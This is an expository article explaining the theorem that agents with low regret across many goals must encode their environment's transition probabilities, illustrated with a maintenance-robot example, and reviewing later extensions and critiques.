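# Goal variety in the theorems that general agents need world models

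## Goal-conditioned agents, regret and world models

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, and a world model is anything that can be used to predict the effects of those actions. Some agents use an explicit world model to simulate several plans and pick the best. Others, called model-free, go straight from observation to action without a separate predictor. Researchers have long disputed whether a capable agent needs a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case that it doesn't in a 1991 paper, "Intelligence without representation". He argued that the world is its own best model, and that a robot that keeps sensing and reacting doesn't need a stored copy. He was arguing against something narrower than the title suggests. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later historical study with the same title,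 quotes him describing his target as an "objective model of the world" whose entries match things one to one, and remarking that critics often took the 1991 paper to advocate no representation at all.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) gave the dispute a mathematical form in *General agents contain world models*. They proved that if an agent does nearly as well as possible on a wide enough range of goals, its behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct how its environment works. The result depends on what counts as "a wide enough range of goals". This section explains the terms using one of their examples, a maintenance robot that can either repair a broken machine or fetch an engineer. The states and numbers below are illustrative.

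### The environment

The theorem models the environment as a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, fixed probabilities for the next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, usually adds a reward to this description, but here there is none because the goals are specified separately. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a), or p for short, is the chance that action a in state s leads next to state s′.

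Suppose the robot's world has four states and three actions. In the first three states, the machine is broken with its cover on ("covered"), broken with its cover off ("open"), or running. In the fourth, the robot is in the engineer's office.

| State | Repair | Walk | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | open 0.9, covered 0.1 | office 0.6, covered 0.4 | covered 1 |
| Open | running 0.8, open 0.2 | office 0.6, open 0.4 | open 1 |
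| Running | running 0.95, covered 0.05 | running 0.95, covered 0.05 | running 0.95, covered 0.05 |
| Office | office 1 | covered 1 | office 1 |

Richens and colleagues make four assumptions about such a process, all standard in the field. The process is finite, and it has at least two actions. It is stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time, as they would if the robot's tools wore out. It is also communicating, meaning that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The process in the table meets this last condition only because a running machine sometimes breaks down again. A robot that could wreck the machine permanently would violate it, so the assumption excludes many real situations.

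They also assume that the agent sees the true state at every step and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) have since relaxed both assumptions.

### Goals

A simple goal consists of a set of wanted state–action pairs and a time when one of them must occur. Richens and colleagues let this time be "now", "next" (one step later) or "eventually" (at any future step). They take the notation from linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about time. LTL also has "always" and "until", but simple goals do not use them. A goal of the form "get to state g eventually", such as "eventually, the machine is running", is called a reach goal.

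Simple goals combine in two ways. In a sequence, the agent must meet each sub-goal in order. A brisk repair is the sequence: now, be in "covered" and repair; next, be in "open" and repair; next, be in "running". The number of sub-goals is the depth, here 3. Goals can also be joined by "or", in which case the agent only has to meet one of them. For example, the robot's overall goal might be the brisk repair or a brisk call for help, which is to walk now, and next be in the office and alert the engineer. The depth of an either-or goal is the depth of its longest sequence, so it is still 3 here. Cifuentes calls the number of alternatives the width, here 2.

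The time words greatly affect how hard a goal is. Starting from "covered", the brisk repair succeeds with probability at most 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, because one slip ruins it, and the brisk call for help succeeds with probability 0.6. If the call for help is replaced with "eventually, be in the office and alert the engineer", its best chance rises to 1, since the robot can keep trying the corridor until it gets through. Every reach goal in a finite, communicating environment can likewise be achieved with probability 1. In their informal account of the robot, Richens and colleagues remark that a very low chance of finding an engineer would favour attempting the repair. Under their assumptions, the chance can be that low only if the search has a deadline.

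When "eventually" appears in a sequence of sub-goals, only the first attempt counts. Take the goal "eventually, be in 'open' and repair; next, be in 'running'". Under the theorem's definition, once the robot has met the first sub-goal, it must meet the second at the next step or the whole sequence fails. The best achievable chance of success is therefore 0.8, the transition probability for that repair. If the robot could try again after a failed repair, as "eventually" would allow in ordinary speech, the best chance would be 1, and the robot's success would give no information about the transition probability.

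Even this small world has a vast number of goals. Its four states and three actions give 12 state–action pairs, which can form 4,096 different sets. Combining each set with one of three time words gives 12,288 simple goals. There are nearly two trillion sequences of three simple goals, and a goal of depth 3 can join any collection of sequences with "or". Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth.

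### The agent and its failure rate

A goal-conditioned policy is a rule that picks an action based on the history so far and a stated goal. The history matters because the best action in a state can depend on which sub-goals the agent has already met. The definition allows any internal mechanism, so the agent could be a neural network, a planner or a lookup table.

Regret, in this literature, is the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible policy. Richens and colleagues measure it as a proportion, which they call the failure rate, δ. Write ψ for a goal and P(ψ | π) for the chance that policy π achieves it from the starting state. An agent has failure rate at most δ on a family of goals if, for every goal ψ in the family,

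P(ψ | π) ≥ (1 − δ) × the best achievable chance of ψ.

If the robot gets the either-or goal with both deadlines and sets off down the corridor, its chance of success is 0.6, when 0.72 was possible. Its shortfall on this goal is 1 − 0.6/0.72, or about 17%. If it had picked up its tools and carried the repair through, the shortfall would have been zero, even though the repair still goes wrong 28% of the time. The name "failure rate" is therefore slightly misleading, because an agent that does as well as anyone could has a failure rate of zero even on a goal that nobody can achieve reliably.

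The bound also depends on the agent's worst goal. A robot that is perfect on every goal in the family except one, which it never achieves, has δ = 1, and every agent meets that bound. Nayebi instead uses the average shortfall over a family, which is closer to how engineers measure trained systems.

### What "world model" means here

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) uses it for systems that predict future observations, systems that predict in a compressed internal code, and language models as implicit world models. The theorems use it more narrowly, to mean an estimate of all the transition probabilities with a known limit on the error of each. For the robot, there are 48 such probabilities (four states, three actions, four possible next states), including the zeros that the table leaves out.

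This is more than a representation of the current state. Researchers often look for such representations inside neural networks. In the best-known case, a small language model trained on moves in the board game Othello turned out to encode the board position in its internal activity. An agent could likewise encode perfectly that the cover is off but have no information about what happens when it tries a repair.

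Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes the transition probabilities, but they state that this does not establish that the agent uses them to plan. The enormous printed table would qualify if its entries were good enough, even though it simulates nothing. Conversely, a robot with an excellent internal model but a poor planner might do so badly on its goals that we could conclude nothing about it from the theorem. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *General agents need world models*, but "contain", the verb in the other version's title, describes the result better.

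The claim itself is this. Suppose the environment meets the assumptions above, and the agent has a failure rate of at most δ on every goal of depth up to n, where n is greater than 1. Then from the policy alone one can compute an estimate of every transition probability p whose error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a robot with δ = 0.1 on goals of depth up to 51, this bound means that the estimate of the 0.8 chance of a successful repair is within about 0.08 of the true value. Greater depth tightens the bound, and any δ below 1 allows an accurate estimate if the depth is large enough. For rare events, the error can be larger relative to the probability. If a running machine has a 0.05 chance of breaking down, the permitted error is about 0.046, nearly as large as the chance itself, so the robot need have learned little more than that breakdowns are uncommon. The proof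 uses far fewer goals than the theorem's statement includes, and the next section describes them.

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two familiar procedures. Planning takes a model and a goal and produces a policy. Given the table and the either-or goal with both deadlines, a planner compares 0.72 with 0.6 and starts the repair. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a model and a policy and infers the goal. An observer who knows the table and sees the robot set off down the corridor can guess that it is trying to reach the engineer. The 2025 theorem covers the remaining case, inferring the model from the policy and the goal. If an observer knows the goal and knows that the robot is choosing optimally, seeing it start the repair shows that the repair is at least as likely to succeed as the call for help. This gives only an inequality between two unknown probabilities, so determining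 their values takes many goals, much as inverse reinforcement learning generally needs the agent's behaviour in several environments to determine the reward.

### Two earlier theorems

The idea that control requires a model goes back at least to Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Their regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that the outcome's entropy is minimal. They proved that the simplest successful regulator responds to each state in one fixed way, without randomising, and this is all they mean by a "model". *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* points out that the fixed response may be the same for every state, so a controller that always did the same thing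 could count as a model of its system. Conant and Ashby also conceded that more complicated regulators might do equally well without being models. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, complained that their title and opening summary badly misdescribe what they had proved. The intuition can perhaps be defended in another form. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as holding and updating beliefs about its environment, though they allow that these beliefs may be trivial.

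Richens and Everitt (2024) give a stronger result in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They keep the goal fixed and vary the environment. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment, and who must make good decisions at once, knowing what has changed but with no chance to experiment. They prove that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. The maintenance robot's equivalent would be to keep one goal while being told of a series of changes, such as a flooded corridor or new parts that fit badly. The theorem does not cover the robot, because it applies only to decisions that do not alter the environment, though *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) cites a 2025 extension by Ceriscioli and Mohan to sequential decisions. Coping with changed environments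 requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals, including the direction of some causes.

### Which goals, and who trains on them

Because the environment is fixed, the variety has to come from the goals, and how varied they are limits how strong the conclusion can be. Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. If the robot's owners only ever ask it to get a broken machine running eventually, a robot that does nothing but repair would succeed every time, even if the 0.9 and the 0.8 in the table were both 0.3. Training can't cover every goal either. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that the space of long-horizon goals is orders of magnitude larger than any bounded agent can explore, and that real agents do well on some tasks and fail on others.

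Being able to give an agent a goal, having trained it on similar goals, and its performing well on that goal are three separate things. A robot that takes instructions in English can be given almost any goal in LTL, suitably paraphrased, but its training may never have included one like it, and it may not perform well. The theorem assumes only that the agent performs well. Which goals must an agent be good at before we can infer its environment from its policy, and does anyone train agents on them?

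## How competence at many goals reveals the transition probabilities

The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes an agent that does well on every goal up to some depth, but its proof uses only one kind of goal, in which the agent chooses between two bets on the same uncertain event. An observer sets many such goals, looks only at the agent's first action on each, and infers the event's probability from these choices. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives all the transition probabilities. The procedure is Algorithm 1 in the paper.

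### The probe goal

Suppose an observer wants to know how often a repair to the open machine gets it running. The robot's table gave this chance as 0.8, but let the new parts fit badly, so that the true value is 0.3. The observer doesn't know this. The robot is in the engineer's office, and the observer gives it the following goal:

> Either repair now and then make ten repair attempts on the open machine, at most three of which get it running; or walk now and then make ten such attempts, more than three of which get it running.

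Let a be the action under study, s the state in which the agent takes it, s′ the next state of interest, and b any other action. A try means taking a in s, and it succeeds if the next state is s′. The probe goal with n tries and threshold k is either to start with a and then succeed at most k times in the n tries, or to start with b and then succeed more than k times.

The first action matters only because it commits the robot to a branch. In the office, "repair" has no effect. Walking takes the robot to the machine, but this gives it no advantage, since it can eventually reach the open machine from anywhere. However, a robot that starts with "repair" can then satisfy only the branch with at most three successes. The robot therefore has to choose a branch before it knows how many repairs will succeed, like a gambler who bets over or under a bookmaker's line before the match starts.

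After that, the robot can do nothing to improve its odds. It can't botch a repair on purpose to keep the count low, because a try counts only when the robot takes the repair action, and that action works with chance 0.3 every time. It can't stop while the count is favourable either, because the goal requires all ten tries. All it has to do is keep coming back to the open machine. The number of successes, X, therefore follows the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of exactly r successes in n independent tries as

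P(X = r) = [n! / (r! (n − r)!)] × p^r × (1 − p)^(n − r).

The best achievable chance is P(X ≤ k) for the branch that starts with a and P(X > k) for the branch that starts with b. The two add up to 1.

To show that no policy can beat these odds, the proof adds an imaginary action that always returns the agent to s immediately from any state. An extra option can't lower the best achievable chance. With this action, the agent has no decisions left that affect the outcome, so any particular order of r successes and n − r failures has probability p^r × (1 − p)^(n − r). The real agent lacks the extra action, but it can keep trying to reach s, and in a finite, communicating environment it gets there with probability 1. It therefore matches the imaginary agent's odds. Adding the probabilities of all the orders that a branch allows gives the binomial figures.

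### Finding the switch

The observer now varies the threshold k. At k = 0, a robot that starts with "repair" needs all ten attempts to fail, so it does better to walk. At k = 10, the "repair" branch always succeeds, because ten attempts can't produce more than ten successes. Somewhere in between, a competent robot switches from walking to repairing. Algorithm 1 raises k one step at a time until this happens.

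| k | Best chance if "repair" comes first | Best chance if "walk" comes first | Perfect robot | Robot with δ = 0.2 | Robot with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | walk | walk | walk |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | walk | walk | walk |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | walk | walk | either |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | repair | repair | either |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | repair | repair | repair |

A perfect robot switches at k = 3, the median of the distribution, because that is the first threshold at which P(X ≤ k) reaches one half. The median of a binomial distribution is never more than 1 away from its mean, np, so dividing the switching point by the number of tries, n, gives p to within 1/n. Here the result, 3/10, happens to be exactly right. The pseudocode for Algorithm 1 first subtracts a half from the switching point, which gives 0.25, but the last step of the proof uses the plain ratio.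 An observer who doesn't know p can conclude from a switch at 3 that p is between about 0.26 and 0.36, since any value outside that range would put the median elsewhere.

An imperfect robot may choose the worse branch if it isn't too much worse. Repairing first at k = 2 gives a chance of 0.383 when 0.617 was possible, a shortfall of 38%. Walking first at k = 3 gives a shortfall of 46%. A robot with a failure rate of at most 0.2 can make neither mistake, so it switches at 3, as the perfect robot does. A robot with δ = 0.5 can make either, so it may switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the observer's estimate will be between 0.2 and 0.4. It can't switch any earlier or later, because the shortfall would be 82%.

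Asking about more attempts makes up for a less competent agent. If the observer asks about a hundred attempts instead of ten, the robot with δ = 0.5 has to switch between k = 28 and k = 32, and the estimate is within 0.02 of p. As the number of attempts grows, the proportion of successes clusters more tightly around p, so the two bets are roughly even for a smaller fraction of the possible thresholds.

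### The error bound

The general argument uses only the robot's choices on either side of the switch. Call the switching point k*. At k* the agent started with a, which a failure rate of at most δ permits only if P(X ≤ k*) is at least (1 − δ) × P(X > k*). Because the two chances add up to 1, this means that

P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ) / (2 − δ).

At k* − 1 the agent started with b, and the same reasoning gives

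P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ) / (2 − δ).

When δ = 0, both right-hand sides are one half, and the two conditions together define the median. A larger δ lets k* drift away from it. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits how far: for any distribution, the chance of a value at least t standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and likewise below it. Putting the two results together, k* can be at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from np. The standard deviation of X is √(np(1 − p)), so dividing by n gives a limit on the error in p of

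√( p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)) ).

To restate this in terms of goal depth, count the sub-goals. The first action is one of them, and each try adds two: be in s and take a, then arrive in s′ or somewhere else. A probe goal with n tries thus has depth N = 2n + 1, and substituting (N − 1)/2 for n gives Theorem 1's bound,

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Ten tries mean a depth of 21. The goals of depth 51 in the earlier calculation contain only 25 tries.

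For a perfect agent the bound is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is the standard error of an estimate of p after watching n real attempts. A failure rate of 0.5 widens the bound as much as discarding half of those attempts would, and a failure rate of 0.9 as much as discarding nine tenths. For p = 0.3 and ten tries, the bound is 0.145 for the perfect robot and 0.205 for the robot with δ = 0.5, but the largest errors they could actually cause were 0 and 0.1. The bound is loose because the Chebyshev inequality holds for every distribution, not just the binomial. When δ is small and there are many tries, a closer approximation is that the error shrinks as δ/√n + 1/n.

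This argument assumes that the agent never randomises. A robot that tossed a fair coin to choose its first action, and then made its ten attempts, would succeed on every probe goal with probability ½P(X ≤ k) + ½P(X > k) = ½. The best possible probability is at most 1, so the robot's failure rate on these goals would never exceed 0.5, yet it would behave the same way whatever the value of p. To extend the theorem to agents that randomise, Cifuentes therefore has to assume that δ is below ½, rather than just below 1, and the bound for these agents has larger constants.

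*World Models in Pieces* uses a slightly different bet, between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. For the transitions that pass its tests, it obtains an error of order 1/n plus a term proportional to δ, which it contrasts with the slower 1/√n of Theorem 1. At depth 100 its limit is 0.67%, where Theorem 1 allows 5.31%. But the comparison uses the loose form of the earlier bound, and it most favours the new bound when agents are nearly perfect, because the term in δ does not shrink with depth. For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, that term permits an error of about 0.026 at any depth, and Theorem 1's limit drops below that once the goals are several hundred sub-goals deep. In a hundred tries, exactly 30 successes and exactly 31 are almost equally likely, so a slightly careless agent can misjudge which is the better bet over a wide range of counts. In Theorem 1's bet, the chance of "at most k" successes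 climbs steeply as k passes the median, which leaves much less room for error.

### How many goals the proof needs

For each transition, the observer sets about n goals, one for each threshold. The maintenance robot has 48 transition probabilities, so with n = 10 tries for each, the observer sets about 480 goals. The theorem assumes competence at every goal of depth up to 21, but the argument uses almost none of that competence. For this robot, the assumed family includes about 10^86 sequences of 21 simple goals, and every collection of those sequences joined by "or".

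The observer can reduce the number of questions further by halving the range of thresholds at each step, which finds a switch in about four questions instead of ten. The bound depends on only two of the agent's choices, those at k* and k* − 1. But nobody can know in advance which two these will be, and a mistake at another threshold could produce a false switch there. The agent must therefore be competent at all n goals for the observer to trust the switch that the search finds.

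The number of transitions is a more serious obstacle. It grows with the square of the number of states, so a grid of 1,000 cells with four possible moves has four million transitions, and ten tries for each would need 40 million goals. Most of these transitions are impossible, since no single move crosses the grid. A person who knew the layout could leave them out, but Algorithm 1 isn't given the layout, and the theorem guarantees an estimate for every transition.

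Each goal is also enormous when written out in linear temporal logic. The logic fragment that the theorem uses has no way to count, so "at most three of ten attempts" has to list every order in which up to three successes could fall. Cifuentes writes each order as a string of ones and zeros, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With ten tries there are 2^10 = 1,024 such strings. At k = 3, 176 of them belong to the "repair" branch and 848 to the "walk" branch, and every one is a sequence of 21 sub-goals. With a hundred tries the number of sequences is about 10^30. In English the goal is still one sentence, with "a hundred" in place of "ten". How hard a goal is to express depends heavily on the language, then, and an agent that takes instructions in English could receive a probe goal that no program could write out in full in LTL. (Other versions of the proof get by with goals that join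 only two sequences.)

### What the probe goals test

The work and waiting between tries don't affect the robot's chance of achieving a probe goal, because the goal has no time limit. After each success, the robot has to wait for the machine to break down again, which takes 20 steps on average at a 0.05 chance per step, and then remove the cover. The ten tries take about 70 steps in all. If the machine broke down once in a million steps, the robot would wait much longer, but the odds in the table would be the same.

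The robot doesn't need to plan after its first action. If it wandered at random from then on, it would eventually make ten repair attempts on the open machine, and it would be as likely to succeed as the most efficient planner. Cifuentes concludes that each of these goals depends on the world only through the single probability it probes, and that the agent reasons only at the first step, where it has to judge whether more than k successes in n tries is more likely than not. To get this right for every k, it needs a good estimate of p and some arithmetic.

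Cifuentes also remarks that a penalty for taking time might make the result false. Suppose the robot had to finish its ten attempts within 50 steps. After every success, it would have to wait a long time for the next breakdown. The "more than three" branch would therefore be much harder to complete than the "at most three" branch, and a perfect robot would switch to repairing at a lower threshold. The switching point would depend on the breakdown rate and the corridor as well as on the repair, so an observer who divided it by ten would get the wrong answer.

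This skill is therefore quite different from the one robotics usually tries to teach. A robot that could reach any state by the quickest route, but always bet on the higher count, would have a failure rate of 1 on the probe goals, because it would bet that way even when it couldn't win. The theorem would then yield nothing about it. The same is true of a robot that knew every transition probability exactly but didn't understand binomial odds.

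### Five conditions on the goals

The proof works because of the following features of the probe goals and of the agent's performance on them. Each feature gives a test for the goals people set for agents in practice.

1. **The goals single out each transition.** The best achievable chance on a probe goal depends on one transition probability and no other, which is how *World Models in Pieces* defines a goal set specific to a transition. The brisk repair of the covered machine lacks this feature. With the original table, its best chance of 0.72 is the product of 0.9 and 0.8, and a robot that had those two figures the wrong way round would lose nothing by it.

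2. **Two outcomes compete.** If the robot's goal were simply to make ten attempts and succeed more than three times, it would make ten attempts whatever it took p to be. Its behaviour depends on p only because a rival bet is on offer and it has to choose between them by its first action.

3. **Attempts repeat.** With a single try, the choice shows only whether p is above or below one half, and each further try divides the range more finely. If a goal ends at the very next step, even an optimal agent's choices put no limits on the transition probabilities, as a second theorem in the same paper shows.

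4. **The outcome is uncertain, even for the best possible agent.** This rules out goals that let the robot retry until it succeeds. There would be no odds to weigh, either, if the repair always worked or never did. One try would settle which, and the bound in that case is zero.

5. **The agent is near-best on all of the goals.** Bad bets about the repair spoil the estimate for the repair and leave the estimate for the corridor untouched. But because the worst goal sets δ, a single total failure removes the guarantee for every transition at once.

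How much the last condition matters in practice is open to dispute. In the paper's experiment, agents that failed completely on some goals still yielded fairly accurate models. *World Models in Pieces*, by contrast, argues that a uniform standard is unattainable. It offers a proof that, for any failure rate δ between 0 and 1, a suboptimal agent will exceed δ on some sufficiently deep goal.

The proof covers less than this suggests, because it applies only to agents without memory, which act on the current state and the goal alone. Such an agent fails even at shallow goals, such as repairing the open machine and, at some later time, walking away from it while it is open. The agent does the same thing every time it finds the machine open, so it can never do both, although an agent with memory could do both with certainty. The proof does not rule out an agent with memory that keeps its failure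 rate low on a few hundred probe goals of fixed depth.

The more persuasive objection in *World Models in Pieces* is practical. Real agents are better at some goals than others, so a maximum over all goals mostly measures what an agent knows least about.

### The claim that there is no model-free path

On their conference poster, Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "No model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities), and advise researchers to focus on learning good world models. This doesn't follow if "model-free" describes how an agent is built and trained, as it usually does, because the theorem places no restriction on training methods. If model-free training produced a robot that bet well on all 480 probe goals, the robot's policy would still contain the transition probabilities, even though nobody had intended it to. The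 poster lists the ability to extract a model from any sufficiently capable agent as a safety benefit, since people could use the model to check the agent's plans. The theorem therefore rules out a general agent whose policy lacks this information, but it doesn't establish which kind of training would produce a general agent more efficiently.

Another of the poster's conclusions is better supported: the difficulty of learning an accurate model limits what agents can do. Anyone who had a sufficiently general agent could run Algorithm 1 on it and obtain each transition probability by asking a few questions. Producing the agent must therefore be at least as hard as producing the model, apart from the effort of asking the questions. When events are too rare or data too scarce for anyone to learn the probabilities, nobody can train an agent that meets the theorem's standard. This argument doesn't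 depend on how the agent works internally.

In a summary for general readers, Richens and colleagues state the point more broadly, as "no capability without understanding", and compare the agent to a chess player who needs a mental model of the board, the moves and the opponent. The comparison does not fit the theorem well, because the proof relies on how an agent's choices change from goal to goal, and a chess program that only plays to win has one goal. The program may well contain a model of chess, but the proof cannot establish that it does. The slogan is also too strong, since the robot that only does repairs gets the machine running every time without any estimate of how often a repair works.

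The poster also suggests that the result could explain emergent capabilities, which are abilities a system shows without being trained for them. On this account, training on simple tasks gives the system a world model, which then lets it solve new tasks. The theorem supports the first step if the simple tasks include something like the probe goals. The second step requires the system to plan with the model, but the theorem shows only that the policy encodes one.

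The poster also describes Algorithm 1 as "unsupervised and universal", because it takes only the agent's policy as input and works on any agent that meets the regret bound. But the policy alone doesn't reveal whether the agent meets the bound. Algorithm 1 returns a number for any agent, even one that has everything wrong, so an observer needs evidence of how often the agent actually succeeds to know that the number is accurate. *World Models in Pieces* proves that for an agent that misses the bound on every goal in a set, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy would have met it.

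An observer can use Algorithm 1 without such evidence by assuming only that the agent's choices are nearly the best by its own estimate of the odds. The proof is unchanged, but the algorithm then recovers the agent's estimate rather than the true probability. If the robot switched at k = 6, the observer could infer that it acts as if about six repairs in ten succeed, but would have to observe repairs on the machine to learn whether they do.

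## Smaller and weaker sets of goals that still suffice

In LTL, a goal that bets on how many of ten repairs succeed joins 1,024 sequences. Cifuentes proves that an observer needs only goals that join two, so the agent must be good at a much smaller range of goals. Other proofs use weaker assumptions about the agent itself, which can act at random, see little of its surroundings or know only part of its environment.

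### Betting on streaks

Let the true chance of a successful repair again be 0.3, and let the observer offer the robot two streaks:

> Either repair now and then succeed at the next r repairs of the open machine, or walk now and then fail at the next s repairs.

The robot commits itself with its first action, as before, and no later action can improve its chance of success. Its best chance is p^r if it starts with "repair" and (1 − p)^s if it starts with "walk". The observer fixes s at 10 and raises r.

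| r | Chance of r successes in a row | Chance of 10 failures in a row | Perfect robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3000 | 0.0282 | repair |
| 2 | 0.0900 | 0.0282 | repair |
| 3 | 0.0270 | 0.0282 | walk |
| 4 | 0.0081 | 0.0282 | walk |

The choice at r = 2 shows that p² is at least (1 − p)^10, so p is at least about 0.245. The choice at r = 3 shows that p³ is at most (1 − p)^10, so p is at most about 0.302. In general, a perfect robot bets on the successes whenever r/s is below log(1 − p)/log p. This ratio rises steadily with p, so an observer who bounds it between two fractions also bounds p. With s = 50, the robot switches its bet between r = 14 and r = 15, which narrows p to between 0.292 and 0.302.

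Richens and colleagues had already used this kind of bet in Algorithm 2, the simplified procedure behind their experiment. It first offers the agent one success against one failure, to learn which is more likely. It then fixes a streak of n for the more likely outcome and lengthens the other streak until the agent switches. The estimate uses the point halfway between the streak lengths just before and after the switch. In the example, this means solving p^2.5 = (1 − p)^10, which gives 0.276. They described the algorithm's error bounds as weaker than those of Algorithm 1. Cifuentes's Theorem 4 gives a bound in which the error shrinks as (log n)/n, and Cifuentes calls the result a clear improvement on Theorem 1.

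Both descriptions are defensible. For a perfect agent, the original bets on a count have an error of order 1/n, slightly better than the streaks' (log n)/n. For an imperfect agent, the streaks do better. Each extra success multiplies the chance of a streak by p, so the two bets are close over only a very narrow range of r. In the table, the wrong choice is 4% worse at r = 3 but about 70% worse at r = 2 or r = 4, so even a robot with δ = 0.6 can misplace the switch by only one step. With the original bets, the range of thresholds at which an imperfect agent may choose wrongly grows as √n.

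Cifuentes's proof for imperfect agents requires goals of depth 6n + 1 instead of 2n + 1, and a failure rate δ below ½. The extra depth covers the case in which the agent misjudges which outcome is more likely. Cifuentes says that this limit on δ only simplifies the proof and that the technique probably works for any δ.

### How much smaller the family is

The number of goals in Theorem 1's family grows doubly exponentially with depth, but the number of goals that join only two sequences grows singly exponentially. For the maintenance robot at depth 21, using only these goals reduces the family from about 2^(10^86) goals to about 10^171.

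No agent could practise 10^171 goals either, but the proof again uses very few of them. It needs about n goals for each transition, roughly as many as the original proof, but each goal is shorter. A bet between streaks of up to ten contains at most 42 sub-goals, and one between streaks of up to a hundred contains at most 402. A program can therefore write these goals out in LTL, which it could not do for the original bet on a hundred tries.

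Rare events account for the logarithm in the error rate. Suppose a running machine has a 0.05 chance of breaking down at each step, and the observer tries to learn this chance by letting the robot bet on either a breakdown in one step or 50 steps without any. The chance of 50 steps without a breakdown is 0.077, so a perfect robot bets on that, and the observer records the chance of a breakdown as zero. A perfect robot prefers to bet on the breakdown only when the alternative is at least 59 steps without one. With a bet on the number of breakdowns, the observer can detect that they happen using only 14 tries, because by then at least one breakdown is more likely than none.

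### Short goals that almost never succeed

The streaks have a serious drawback for training, because at s = 50 and r = 15 even the best possible robot succeeds only about once in 56 million attempts. In the original bet, the chances of the two branches add up to 1, so the best agent succeeds at least half the time, however many tries the goal includes.

A robot that learned only from whether it had achieved its goal would learn almost nothing from the streaks. To discover that a streak of 50 failures is likelier than a streak of 15 successes, it would have to attempt each roughly ten billion times before the difference exceeded two standard errors. For the corresponding bet on a count, "at most 15 of 50" against "more than 15", about a hundred attempts at each would be enough. An outside observer who wanted to check the robot's competence by confirming its failure rate would also need to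 watch billions of runs.

Any goal that prescribes the outcome of each of 50 tries has the same difficulty. When p is 0.3, no single order of successes and failures has a probability above 0.7^50, so the goal must allow at least about 28 million different orders to give even the best robot a 50% chance. Short goals of this kind will almost certainly fail, and those with good odds are extremely long, at least in a language with no way to express counts.

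A robot could still become competent at the streaks by estimating p from individual repairs. The two streaks are equally likely when p is about 0.302, and a robot that watched some 250,000 repairs would know p precisely enough to work out which streak was more likely. These goals therefore suit an agent that estimates probabilities and calculates with them, but they are almost useless as a source of reward for one that doesn't. An agent can receive a short goal, and a theorem needs only short goals, but this is little evidence of whether ordinary reinforcement learning could teach them.

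### Agents that randomise

Cifuentes's Theorem 2 covers agents that choose at random, if δ is below ½. This condition excludes an agent that just tosses a coin. The proof again uses the original bets on a count, but the observer now needs to know how likely the agent is to start with each action, and looks for the threshold at which "repair" becomes the more likely first action. An observer who could see only actions would have to set the same goal many times to estimate those probabilities.

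Randomising lets an agent perform well enough while knowing a little less. In the earlier bet on ten repairs, with a threshold of two successes, a robot with δ = 0.2 that always made the same choice had to walk. Tossing a coin succeeds half the time, when 0.617 was possible. This is a shortfall of 19%, within the 20% allowed, so a robot that can randomise need not know which bet is better. At a threshold of three, the better bet has a chance of 0.650, and the coin would fall short by 23%, which exceeds the limit. By the theorem, an agent must favour the better bet once that bet's chance exceeds ½ by more than δ/(2(1 − δ)).

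With n tries, the resulting limit on the error is

√( 2p(1 − p)L/n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) ).

For p = 0.3 and a hundred tries, this allows an error of 0.081 when δ = 0.2, while Theorem 1 allows 0.051 for an agent that doesn't randomise. At δ = 0.49 the two limits are 0.165 and 0.064. Cifuentes compares the difference to tests for prime numbers, where a randomised test relies on simpler facts about arithmetic than the best-known deterministic test.

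Nayebi also allows random choices and requires a low shortfall only on average over a distribution of tasks. The proof again reduces prediction to bets between two outcomes, and shows that low regret limits how often the agent can take the worse one. Bets with a clear margin carry most of the information, because misjudging a close one adds little regret. An average can constrain p tightly when the tasks cover every threshold. With a hundred repairs, a robot that took p to be 0.5 instead of 0.3 would bet wrongly at 20 thresholds, and its average shortfall over all thresholds would be about 0.17. If training rarely included those 20 thresholds, the same mistake would barely affect the average.

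### Agents that cannot see the state

Cifuentes's Theorem 3 extends the result for randomising agents, with the same error limit, to agents that receive only an observation, which may leave the true state uncertain. The original proof doesn't cover this case, because its best policy uses the current state to choose actions that lead to the next try. Suppose the robot's sensors fail and everything looks the same to it. If it follows a fixed rule from observations to actions, it will either walk for ever or repair for ever. To get from the office to the open machine, it must walk to the machine and then remove the cover, so neither rule works. If it picks its actions at random, it will eventually do both in the right order.

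Wandering at random doesn't lower the robot's chances on these bets, since they have no time limit. The robot can achieve the goal without ever knowing when it is making a repair attempt.

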